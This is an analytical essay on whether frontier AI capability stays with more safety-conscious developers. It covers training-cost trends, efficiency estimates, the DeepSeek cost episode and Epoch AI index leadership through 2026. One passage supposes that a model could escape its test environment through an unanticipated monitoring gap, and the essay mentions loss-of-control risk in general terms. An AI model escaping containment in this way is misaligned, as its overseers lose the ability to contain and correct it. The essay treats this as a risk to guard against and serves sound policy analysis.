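# Whether frontier AI capability concentrates among more careful developers

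## What is the objection, and what must be true for it to hold?

A handful of companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI compete with them, as do several Chinese developers. Many researchers expect these models to become dangerous, either because someone uses one to cause mass harm or because its developers lose control of it. In the Delphi study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 specialists assessed 24 kinds of AI risk over several rounds of polling. For 18 of these risks, they put the chance of catastrophe between 2025 and 2030 at 10% or more under business as usual. The study defined catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on a similar scale.

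Some researchers think the danger comes mainly from the least careful developer, because one developer is enough to cause a disaster. Others object that this developer rarely matters, because well-resourced, safety-conscious laboratories reach dangerous capabilities first. This objection combines four separate claims.

### Terms

The *frontier* is the highest level of general capability that any known model has reached at a given date. This definition is limited to known models because companies use models internally before releasing them, and outsiders cannot score models they have no access to. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score for each model. Scores like these can be used to express the gap between developers as time. If the leader first reaches some score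 in January and a rival reaches it in September, the rival's *lag* is eight months.

*Compute* is the processing power used to train or run a model. Training sets the model's parameters, also called weights, and anyone with a copy of the weights has the model. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, such as Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can watch for misuse and cut off users. Publishing the weights permanently ends that control, as Pilz, Heim and Brown emphasise in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023).

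A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which capabilities count as dangerous and what the developer will do when a model has them. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (2024) describes these policies as the first plans for managing catastrophic risk that major AI companies made public. Some frameworks include a *pause commitment*, a pledge to stop developing or deploying a model if adequate protections are missing.

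### The weakest-link argument

According to the weakest-link argument, the least careful developer able to build a dangerous system sets the risk for everyone. The harm would reach people who never dealt with that developer, and the worst of it would be permanent, so other developers' care cannot make up for it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, gave a bleak version of this argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022; AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). He argues that because the chips that train AI are everywhere and algorithms keep improving, five other actors will be able to destroy the world two years after the leading actor can. If all the powerful actors hold back together, they only postpone the deadline. He argues that building a weak, safe system does not help either, because a rival (his example is Facebook's AI laboratory) catches up six months later and builds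 the strong version. Yudkowsky concludes that the leader would have to carry out a "pivotal act", a step drastic enough to stop everyone else from building an unsafe system.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, attributes the problem to the number of players, because many countries and corporations, each with its own objective, drive one another into a race. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, applies similar reasoning to deliberate misuse. An attacker whom one model refuses will probably try several more, so security across the industry depends heavily on the weakest frontier models the attacker can reach. A careless developer therefore matters for misuse once outsiders can access its model, but it may matter for loss of control earlier, while the model is still inside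 the company.

### The objection

Scott Alexander's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) sets out the core of the objection in explaining why people who feared AI did not campaign against AI companies as environmentalists campaign against oil companies. Part of his explanation was that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had written a doctoral thesis on superintelligence, OpenAI's founders presented it as a safeguard against dangerous AI, and former OpenAI safety researchers had started Anthropic. He also argued that a single team with a clear lead could study safety at its own pace, so "it would be nice if the leading teams stayed leading." In his view, shaming AI companies would slow the ones that could be shamed and hand the lead to those just behind, such as Facebook and Salesforce, which cared less about safety. Katja Grace describes the same worry in AI Impacts'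 *Let's think about slowing down AI*, that if campaigners press the careful companies, "the reckless ones will get there first."

Alexander and Yudkowsky agree on a lot, and both use Facebook as their example of a careless follower. Much of their disagreement is about the length of the lead and what anyone could do with it. In Alexander's illustration, which uses dates he says he made up, OpenAI reaches superintelligence in 2040 and Facebook in 2044. Yudkowsky speaks of six months to two years.

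Others have made parts of the same case. Pilz and his co-authors expect the developers that spend most on compute to encounter dangerous capabilities first, and infer that overseeing those few can address the most severe risks "at least for a time." Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the company's strategy is to try to show "that it's possible to build carefully and succeed commercially," so that rivals would compete on safety too. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (2026), thinks Anthropic and OpenAI dominate frontier progress and others will struggle to catch up. He adds that China is far enough behind for the West to slow down without losing its advantage.

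The strongest form of the objection is that dangerous abilities appear first in the most capable models, which only a few companies can pay to build. These companies employ safety researchers, test for the dangers and keep their weights private. On this view, they find a dangerous ability before anyone else has it, fix what they can in their own models, warn governments and use their stronger systems to build defences. By the time a careless developer builds a model with the same ability, the world has had time to prepare and the defenders have stronger models.

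Much depends on what "rarely" means. Suppose there are ten dangerous capabilities, and a careful firm has an independent 90% chance of being first to each. Careful firms would then be first to all ten only about 35% of the time. Whether the exceptions matter depends on how much harm a single one could do.

### Four premises

For the objection to reassure anyone, four things have to be true:

1. Cost keeps the frontier to a few firms.
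2. Those firms are more careful than the rest.
3. Their lead is long enough to be useful.
4. Their care is good enough to prevent disaster at the front.

Only a high cost of entry gives a reason to expect the same kind of firm to be in front when dangerous capabilities arrive. If a record-breaking training run cost no more than a feature film, a hedge fund or a rich enthusiast with no interest in safety could pay for next year's record, even if today's leaders were careful, well ahead of their rivals and free of accidents.

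However, any developer with enough money can meet a high price, so the premise that the leaders are more careful needs separate support. Suppose three firms can afford to build frontier models and are far ahead of everyone else. Two have excellent precautions and never suffer an accident, while the third is just as rich and releases whatever it trains. The weakest link is then one of the leaders, and keeping poorer developers out does not make that firm any safer.

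Arriving first helps only if the leader, or a government it warns, has time to act before others catch up. Pilz and colleagues describe this interval as a critical period, in which society might build defensive tools or tighten controls on laboratory equipment and made-to-order DNA. Suppose a careful firm finds that its new model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen. It blocks access to that ability and alerts the authorities, who need two years to bring every DNA supplier under screening. A careless rival reaches the same ability in five months and publishes the weights, so the harm happens even though the careful firm came first. Fixing a software flaw may take only a few weeks, while setting up worldwide screening may take far longer. For some threats, no lead may be long enough to build an adequate defence, since Pilz and colleagues warn that biotechnology may greatly favour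 the attacker. A lead can also vanish without any rival's research catching up, if the leader publishes its own weights, if thieves steal them, or if a competitor uses *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

The requirement that the leaders' care be good enough applies only to developers at the frontier. A firm could be five years ahead and more careful than any rival, and its model could still escape from a test environment through a monitoring gap that nobody had thought of. It would still be true that the least careful developer didn't matter, but this would no longer be reassuring, and reassurance was the reason for raising the objection. Alexander's wording doesn't rule this out. He expected OpenAI to try "whatever half-baked alignment measures" researchers had by then, alignment being the work of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers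 intend. That is a claim about OpenAI's willingness to try such measures, which could still fail.

The premises can also undermine one another. If training became cheap, leads would probably shrink as well. More awkwardly for the objection, caution can shrink the lead that is supposed to make it worthwhile. Pilz and colleagues note that the gap could narrow if frontier developers put safety ahead of new capabilities. They add that even when the leaders recognise a model as uncontrollable and don't deploy it, the ability to build one keeps spreading. The objection therefore holds only if the leaders are cautious enough to make use of their lead while still moving fast enough to stay ahead.

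### Three meanings of caution

People who call a developer careful may mean what it promises, how its safeguards perform, or what it gives up when restraint is costly.

Promises are the easiest to inspect, since companies publish them, but they can be weaker than they look. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) argues that OpenAI's safety framework leaves the company free to omit practices that a reader might think it requires. The paper also interprets the framework's request to assess competitive dynamics as a way to make OpenAI more tolerant of deploying dangerous capabilities. A framework can also fail when a developer applies it, because a developer that tests its own model may wrongly conclude that the model falls below the danger threshold. *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* calls for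 mechanisms to hold developers accountable for that mistake.

Safeguards are the technical measures that stop a model from helping with serious harm: training it to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring its reasoning. Outsiders can attack these safeguards and record what happens, so they can observe this kind of caution directly instead of trusting the developer. Until recently, there was little to compare. FAR.AI complains that developers described their safeguards in their own terms and usually measured a new model against their previous one, which shows improvement but doesn't show how the new model compares with rivals' models. Even a good test of resistance to malicious users is poor evidence that a company can control a model that acts against the company.

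Restraint that sacrifices a competitive advantage is the hardest kind to observe, because developers can show it only when safety and advantage conflict. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* calls this a collective-action problem, because a developer that slows down for safety bears the competitive disadvantage alone, while the benefit goes to society at large. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down on its own. FAR.AI does mention a leading laboratory that delayed a launch until it could add stronger biological and cyber safeguards, though such a delay is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead.

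A developer can make promises, build good safeguards or show restraint without doing the other two, because each requires different things. A promise needs a policy team and an executive's approval, often long before it binds. Good safeguards need engineers and money, but they also protect a company from scandal, so a firm indifferent to catastrophe might still build them. Restraint needs leaders who will accept a loss while competitors gain. A rich developer could therefore have excellent filters and never hold back a product, while a poorer one could withhold a valuable model but release others with filters that are easy to bypass. Evidence about one kind of caution is weak evidence about the others, especially when it comes from a period in which developers gave up little by showing restraint.

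### More careful, or careful enough

A ranking of developers can help show whether the leaders are more careful than the rest, but it can't show whether they are careful enough, because some developer will rank first however low the general standard. FAR.AI built its minimum standard for safeguards entirely from defences that developers already use, so a model that passes has kept up with its peers. FAR.AI describes its leaderboard as "a floor, not a clean bill of health." Amodei draws the same distinction when he says that Anthropic has tried to put prudence ahead of profit, and that the risks now demand still more prudence, including slower capability development.

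What counts as "enough" depends on the harm one has in mind. Yudkowsky sets what he presents as a very low bar: he would accept a powerful AGI that did a decisive piece of engineering with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He believes present techniques are not on course to achieve even that. Someone who worries about the Delphi panel's threshold of a million deaths would ask for much more. The two could agree on how the developers rank and how long each lead is, and still disagree about whether the leading company is safe.

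## Did the cost of computing keep frontier AI to a few firms?

The objection's first premise is that frontier models stay too expensive for all but a few developers. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that the largest training runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027, so that "only the most well-funded organizations" could finance them. They also cited Amodei, who expected developers to spend close to a billion dollars on a single run as early as 2024.

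The cost of matching any particular model falls quickly, which is an obvious reason to doubt the forecast. Pilz and colleagues addressed this objection in 2023. In their model, a capability can spread to more and more developers while the same big spenders stay in front.

### Access and performance

Pilz and colleagues begin by modeling how a developer turns money into performance. A developer that invests *i* dollars gets performance *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)), where *f*ₕ converts dollars into computing operations at a rate that depends on the price of chips, and *f*ₐ converts operations into performance at a rate that depends on the training methods.

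The computing power per dollar of machine learning chips has roughly doubled every two years. Between 2012 and 2022, the compute needed to reach a fixed score in image recognition halved every nine months because algorithms improved. As a result, the cost of training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of this improvement. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. The *performance effect* is that the same money buys more performance, so developers who could already afford the old capability get a better one.

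They illustrate both with an imaginary "Capability X", which appears once a model passes a certain level of performance. At first, nobody can afford to train such a model. After one round of improvement the largest investor can, then a mid-sized company, and eventually an individual. By then, the largest investor has moved far beyond X, and its models will probably be the first to gain whatever capability comes next. The objection relies on dangerous capabilities arriving in this order. But the individual still has X, and a model that can help someone make a pathogen is just as useful for that purpose when better models exist.

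The example assumes that every developer's spending stays constant, that all of them benefit equally from better methods, and that nobody can use a model they did not train. But the leaders have raised their spending faster than others and have become secretive about their methods. OpenAI published the architecture of GPT-2 in 2019, but in 2023 it published almost nothing about how it built GPT-4. Both trends widen the gap, though other developers can close it immediately if they get a leading model's weights because they were published or stolen.

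Pilz and colleagues also note that the richest developer may not be the first to reach some dangerous abilities, because these could arise in small, specialised models. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of the compute used for OpenAI's GPT-3, and similar tools might help someone design a biological weapon. Pilz and colleagues consider such cases exceptions, but the objection that the richest developers come first hardly applies to them.

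### How long a bigger budget keeps a developer ahead

The model gives the order in which developers arrive, without dates. Some simple arithmetic supplies them. Suppose that better methods cut the compute needed for any given capability *g*-fold each year, and that a follower has 1/*k* of the leader's compute budget. After *t* years, matching the leader's old model takes only 1/*g*ᵗ of the original compute. The follower can afford this once *g*ᵗ = *k*, which gives

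lag = ln(*k*) / ln(*g*) years.

For a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget, the lag is about 25 months if *g* is 3, 15 months if *g* is 6, and 7 months if *g* is 60. The cost of training GPT-3 provides a rough check on *g*. Pilz and colleagues report that OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million training it in 2020, and that two years later a company called Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price. By that claim, the cost fell slightly more than threefold a year, including the effect of cheaper chips.

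Because the formula is logarithmic, even an enormous budget gives the leader only a modest lead. With *g* at 3, a leader that spends 100 times as much as its follower is 50 months ahead, only twice the lead it would have if it spent 10 times as much. Doubling the budget adds about eight months to the lead if *g* is 3, and two months if *g* is 60.

The follower's delay depends heavily on how spending changes. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of frontier training runs grew 2.4-fold a year. If *g* is 3 and the leader's budget grows at that rate while the follower's stays flat, the follower waits almost ten months longer for each year's model than for the previous year's. If the follower raises its spending as fast as the leader does, a tenfold disadvantage delays it by only 14 months instead of 25. Cheaper chips also shorten the delay, from the original 25 months to 19 if computing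 power per dollar doubles every two years.

### How fast efficiency improves

The answer therefore depends on *g*, which nobody knows well. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gives the most familiar estimate, that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), or falls nearly threefold a year.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, reached a higher figure by another method. They placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using the approach behind the ECI. They then estimated how much capability extra compute adds by comparing Llama models of different sizes within each of three generations, because Meta had used the same training recipe throughout a generation. They attributed any progress at the frontier that extra compute could not explain to better methods. Their central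 estimate is sixfold a year, but the result ranges from no improvement to fiftyfold depending on which Llama generation is used for the comparison.

The highest estimate is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, the author identified the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and measured how fast the compute needed fell. The median fall across levels was 16-fold a year, and an average using the author's own weights was 60-fold. The author expected a fall of about 20-fold in the following year.

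Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews most of this literature, and its author, who contributed to some of the estimates, doesn't trust any of them very much. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and benchmarks become too easy within a year or two, so researchers draw trend lines through a handful of points. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from those two models gives a gain in compute efficiency of more than 200-million-fold a year. The author's best guess is tenfold a year, though he says that guess might change from one day to the next.

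The table shows what these estimates imply for a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute.

| Source | Central estimate of *g* | Range | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 | 1.5 to 64 (95% interval, recalculated on newer data) | 25 (7 to 68) |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 1 to 50 (across Llama generations) | 15 (7 to never) |
| Epoch AI | 10 | 2 to 50 (80% interval) | 12 (7 to 40) |
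| MIRI | 20 | 2 to 200 (80% interval) | 9 (5 to 40) |

A later estimate is lower than all of these. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combined four sources to estimate about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of roughly 1.5 to 7.5. But he gave most weight to the compute needed to run a model, whereas a follower's lag depends on the compute needed to train one.

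A single value of *g* may also be the wrong way to describe progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that the most important improvements help large training runs far more than small ones. For a tiny run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, better algorithms might have reduced the compute needed by only a factor of 20 over ten years, less than chips improved in the same period. If this is right, hobbyists and university groups gain much less from the access effect than the formula implies. A company with a tenth of OpenAI's compute still trains at a very large scale and would get most of the benefit. The evidence is thin, because the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP and the conclusions about modern models are extrapolated across another five orders of magnitude.

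### What happened to costs

The forecast that the largest training runs would become more expensive has held up well so far. Cottier and colleagues estimated that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, cost about $40 million, counting electricity and the value the chips lost during the final run. Their trend implies about $360 million for the largest runs by September 2025, and Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reported around then that the most advanced models cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the compute used in the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year and has probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP.

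Buying the hardware to train a frontier model can cost much more than the training run. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware used for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, twenty times the cost they assign to the training. An owner can use the chips again for the next model, but it has to raise the money first. Rental prices were on average about double the cost of using one's own chips, but a developer that rents needs far less capital, provided it can find a cloud company with enough spare capacity.

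Rising costs did not stop other developers from training models at the scale of GPT-4. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and was the first model known to exceed 10²⁵. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above that threshold, from twelve developers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic accounted for 19 of the models. The other developers included the French start-up Mistral, the Chinese companies ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu, and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Several entries are uncertain because Epoch AI often inferred compute from benchmark scores when a developer had disclosed too little. When tested on models with known compute, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Some of the smaller developers' models are close enough to the threshold that they may fall below it.

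The spread is even clearer at lower levels of training compute. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) counted two models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP in 2017, 32 by 2022 and 127 by 2024.

Among the models for which Epoch AI gives a number, only xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 exceed 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, and the figure for Opus is speculative. Grok-3 has the highest estimate, at 4.6 × 10²⁶. Musk founded xAI in 2023, so within about two years a new company had trained a model with roughly twenty times the compute of GPT-4. The cost of a record training run kept out developers without billions of dollars, but it did not limit the frontier to the firms that led when GPT-4 appeared, or favor more cautious developers.

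### The DeepSeek episode

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's o1 only months after o1 appeared. News outlets reported that R1 cost less than $6 million to train, and many people concluded that frontier AI had become cheap.

The number came from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model from which it made R1. DeepSeek multiplied the 2.8 million chip-hours used to train V3 by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get $5.6 million. DeepSeek said in the same report that this excluded earlier research and experiments. It also excluded salaries, the purchase of chips and the further training that turned V3 into R1. DeepSeek later put the cost of that further training at about $294,000.

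The omitted costs matter a great deal. Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as its final training run. For the four models they studied most closely, research staff made up 29% to 49% of the total cost. If V3 was similar, developing it cost perhaps $10 million to $45 million, not counting the purchase of chips. This is only a rough guide, since their salary figures come from American companies.

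The small final training run for DeepSeek's V3 was less surprising than headlines suggested. DeepSeek's published figures for V3's size and training data imply about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a sixth of GPT-4's compute. V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4. If training efficiency triples each year, matching GPT-4 by then should have taken about a seventh of GPT-4's compute. V3 was better than GPT-4, so DeepSeek did somewhat better than that trend. Epoch AI similarly finds R1's arrival less mysterious if efficiency improves several-fold a year, especially if DeepSeek also relied heavily on distillation.

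DeepSeek came near the frontier, yet none of its models is among the 33 on Epoch AI's list of those with the largest training runs. This is evidence against the first premise, because it shows that counting the largest runs understates how many developers can get close to the frontier.

### Record runs and near-frontier models

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analyses 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of difficult multiple-choice questions. Its regression divides each model's score into the parts due to training compute, methods shared across the field, the developer's own methods, and peculiarities of the model.

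Compute accounts for an estimated 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. But below the frontier, the compute needed for a modest score (15% after correcting for guessing) fell 50-fold among the major developers during the study period, and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers are included.

The result for the frontier is less certain than it looks. Mertens and colleagues calculate that compute grew about 5,000-fold between Llama 2, the best model at the start of their period, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best at the end. This relies on an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's estimate is 6.4 × 10²⁵, about sixty times lower, which would reduce the growth to about 80-fold. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that such estimates are very uncertain, but compute remained the main source of frontier progress when they excluded the models that depended on them. They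 also left out reasoning models, which use extra compute to work through a problem before answering. This is a serious gap because these models set the records on Epoch AI's index from late 2024 onwards.

Their findings on developers' own methods suggest that secrecy may not preserve a lead. Some developers use compute up to 61 times as efficiently as others, but the clearest advantages belong to Microsoft and Nvidia, neither of which had the best model at the start or end of the period. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are too imprecise to show whether those firms have any advantage. Mertens and colleagues conclude that proprietary methods do less to advance the frontier than to fit existing abilities into smaller, cheaper models.

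The first premise is therefore right about record-setting runs but wrong about near-frontier capability, which a dozen or more developers could afford. By 2025, record-setting runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars, which only a few developers could pay, and Epoch AI lists only OpenAI and Google DeepMind as the makers of record-setting reasoning models between September 2024 and October 2025. If a dangerous ability depends on the largest general-purpose models, their cost means that a very rich developer will probably have it first. On the central estimates in the table, a competitor with a tenth of the compute could then train its own version within about nine months to two years, and sooner if it increased its spending.

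## Who has held the frontier since 2020?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made every model that set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index from March 2023 to September 2026, and OpenAI made most of them. This is as would be expected if only a few companies can pay for record-setting models. It is much less clear who led before 2023, though by one estimate Microsoft and Nvidia did for about six weeks.

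### From GPT-3 to GPT-4

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, rates each model by the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a person would need. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives METR's estimate for GPT-3 as nine seconds, up from about two seconds for GPT-2. For models from before 2023, METR has figures only for OpenAI's, so they don't show whether anyone else had caught up.

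Epoch AI extended its index back to December 2021 to fill part of this gap, but stopped there because it had usable data on only two models from 2019 and 2020. The extended index begins with DeepMind's Gopher, announced on 8 December 2021, which scores 104. Google's GLaM followed five days later with 109, and Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG reached 110 in January 2022. OpenAI took the lead that March with GPT-3.5, at 119. DeepMind's Chinchilla (111) and Google's PaLM (115) were announced within the next three weeks, but neither matched it.

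These scores are rough. The 90% interval for Megatron-Turing NLG runs from 94 to 127, so the model could have been far worse than Gopher or as good as GPT-4. PaLM's interval overlaps most of GPT-3.5's, so Google may have been ahead in the spring of 2022. Epoch AI advises caution with any score from before 2023 because those models have few benchmark results.

If the central estimates are right, GPT-3.5 led for 364 days, until OpenAI replaced it with GPT-4 in March 2023. In that case, OpenAI would have held the frontier continuously for almost two years. Epoch AI doubts that any model before GPT-4 had such a long lead, but it bases that judgement on the same uncertain scores.

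DeepMind, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia published test results for their five models but did not release the models. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3.5. A company may keep a model private out of caution, or because it is expensive to run or has no obvious market, and benchmark scores don't show which reason applied.

### Records since GPT-4

From 2023 onwards there are enough test results for a proper count. Epoch AI assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the model's capability *C*, the benchmark's difficulty *D*, and a slope *a* that describes how sharply scores rise with capability:

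expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, then rescales them so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. When Epoch AI launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling in METR's task length.

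The table counts each model that beat every earlier model when it came out, using Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026.

| Developer | Records | Record-setting models | Months in first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 13 | GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, o1-mini, o1, o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro | 33 |
| Anthropic | 3 | Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Fable 5 | 7 |
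| Google | 2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | under 2 |

OpenAI led for about 80% of this period and Anthropic for about a sixth of it. The objection therefore depends far more on OpenAI's caution than on Anthropic's, even though people who make it often have Anthropic in mind.

The exact count depends on the edition of the index. Epoch AI estimates all the scores jointly, so new test results for one model can change the scores of others. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Epoch AI put it one point ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro, at 161 to 160, as ProPakistani reported. Another edition from that summer has GPT-5.5 Pro ahead, at 161.3 to 161.0, which would leave Anthropic with two records. The September edition puts Fable 5 ahead again, by 0.8 points. At five points per doubling of task length, that lead corresponds to tasks only about 11% longer.

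Google's second record has also changed between editions. In an earlier edition, Gemini 3 Pro scored two points higher than GPT-5.2, which came out three weeks after it. By September 2026, GPT-5.2 was slightly ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, and Epoch AI scored a stronger version, GPT-5.2 Pro, two points above Google's model. These revisions shift credit among the same three companies.

### How long a lead lasts

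GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models between then and June 2026, which held the lead for a median of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 led the longest of these, at 98 days.

In eight of the 17 changes of leading model in the September edition, one OpenAI model replaced another, so The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* is only partly right to treat these short stays as a sign of much fiercer competition. Counted by company, OpenAI has had three unbroken leads of roughly six to seven months since September 2024. Both of Google's leads lasted less than a month. Anthropic's first two lasted 40 and 84 days, and its third had reached 84 days when Epoch AI collected the September data.

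Many of the changes are also too small to mean much. Epoch AI counts any increase in the central estimate as a new record. Since September 2024, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year, or two points every seven weeks, while a typical score is uncertain by two or three points in either direction. Only two of the 17 new leaders, o1-mini and o1, have a 90% interval entirely above the previous leader's. OpenAI pulled away with these reasoning models in late 2024. When intervals overlap, it is hard to be sure which model is better, though the two aren't necessarily equally capable.

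GPT-4's year in the lead is open to the same doubt, because Claude 3 Opus overtook it by 0.3 points. If that margin counts as a tie, OpenAI stayed in front until Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared in June 2024, fifteen months after GPT-4.

### Three challengers

xAI is the best candidate for a fourth company at the frontier. It released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, when OpenAI's month-old o3-pro was the leading model. In the September 2026 edition, Grok 4 scores 146.9, just below o3-pro at 147.5 and OpenAI's o3 at 147.1. In an edition with data to December 2025, Grok 4 beats o3 but trails o3-pro by 1.3 points. xAI came within about a point of a record, a gap smaller than the uncertainty in the scores.

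xAI took the lead on METR's measure with Grok 4, which has a task length of 110 minutes in Epoch AI's copy of the results, against 91 for o3. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 reached 114 minutes four weeks later, and GPT-5 reached 137 two days after that. The comparison leaves out o3-pro, which has no METR figure, and the interval for Grok 4 runs from 48 to 232 minutes. Still, xAI had at least caught up with the leaders by the summer of 2025, so the three companies' dominance has not prevented a rich newcomer from reaching the frontier.

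DeepSeek's R1 caused far more excitement in January 2025, yet it was further from a record. It scores 139.7 on Epoch AI's index, three points below o1, which OpenAI had released five weeks earlier. METR also measured a shorter time horizon for R1 than for o1, 27 minutes compared with 39. R1 did beat o1-mini, which held the record until mid-December. Epoch AI finds that American companies have made every record-setting model since 2023.

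Meta, formerly Facebook, is the careless follower in Alexander's and Yudkowsky's examples. It released Muse Spark in April 2026 and updated it in July and August. The three versions score 152.6, 154.3 and 155.2, each between six and just over eight points below the leader on its release date. In another edition of the index, the first version scores 154.6, still more than three points below the record at the time. On this evidence, Alexander was right to expect Facebook to remain a follower, at least up to the summer of 2026.

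### The latest models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra soon afterwards. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the two are level on Epoch AI's index. He adds that early users were unenthusiastic about OpenAI's new models but had spent very little time with them.

Google was close behind. Mowshowitz's figures put its Gemini 4 Neon one point behind GPT-6.2 Astra and four behind Fable 5.2 on the Intelligence Index, a rival measure from the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026). Google may have led for a while that autumn. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* says two other Gemini 4 models, Argon and Carbon, set the standard shortly before Fable 5.2 arrived, but it cites individual tests and no overall index.

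### How much the choice of index matters

The two indices can differ considerably for the same month. In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were almost level on Epoch AI's index. But according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*, Anthropic held the top two places on the Intelligence Index, and Fable 5 was about five points ahead of GPT-5.5, the best model from any other company. Part of the difference is that Epoch AI also scores GPT-5.5 Pro, which is stronger than GPT-5.5. The indices also rank some of the same models differently. Epoch AI ranks GPT-5.5 above Claude Opus 4.8, while Artificial Analysis ranked Opus 4.8 higher.

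By September, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were tied for first place on Artificial Analysis's index, with 53 points each. The older Fable 5 had scored higher in June, at 64.9, because Artificial Analysis was then using a different version of the index. Such changes make its published scores hard to use for a history covering several years. Epoch AI re-estimates the scores of old models along with new ones, so scores within any single edition are comparable.

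Some results in Epoch AI's index come from developers, who may report the tests on which their models do best. Epoch AI tries to limit this bias by running its own tests and collecting results from independent leaderboards. It also sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models tune them more heavily to popular benchmarks, which would make those models look closer to the frontier than they are.

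An overall score can also hide differences between the leaders. Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2* compares Anthropic's Fable 5.2 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Fable 5.2 leads on most of the tests, but Gemini 4 Carbon leads on automating business tasks, by 53.9% to 51.4%. Anyone who cared mainly about that work would name Google as the leader.

### Models the public rankings miss

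A company can be ahead without appearing on any public ranking. According to Epoch AI's data, OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. Between those dates, Google set its first record with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scores more than two points below o3. Google's few weeks in first place may therefore partly reflect OpenAI's release schedule, although the December version of o3 could have been weaker than the one OpenAI released.

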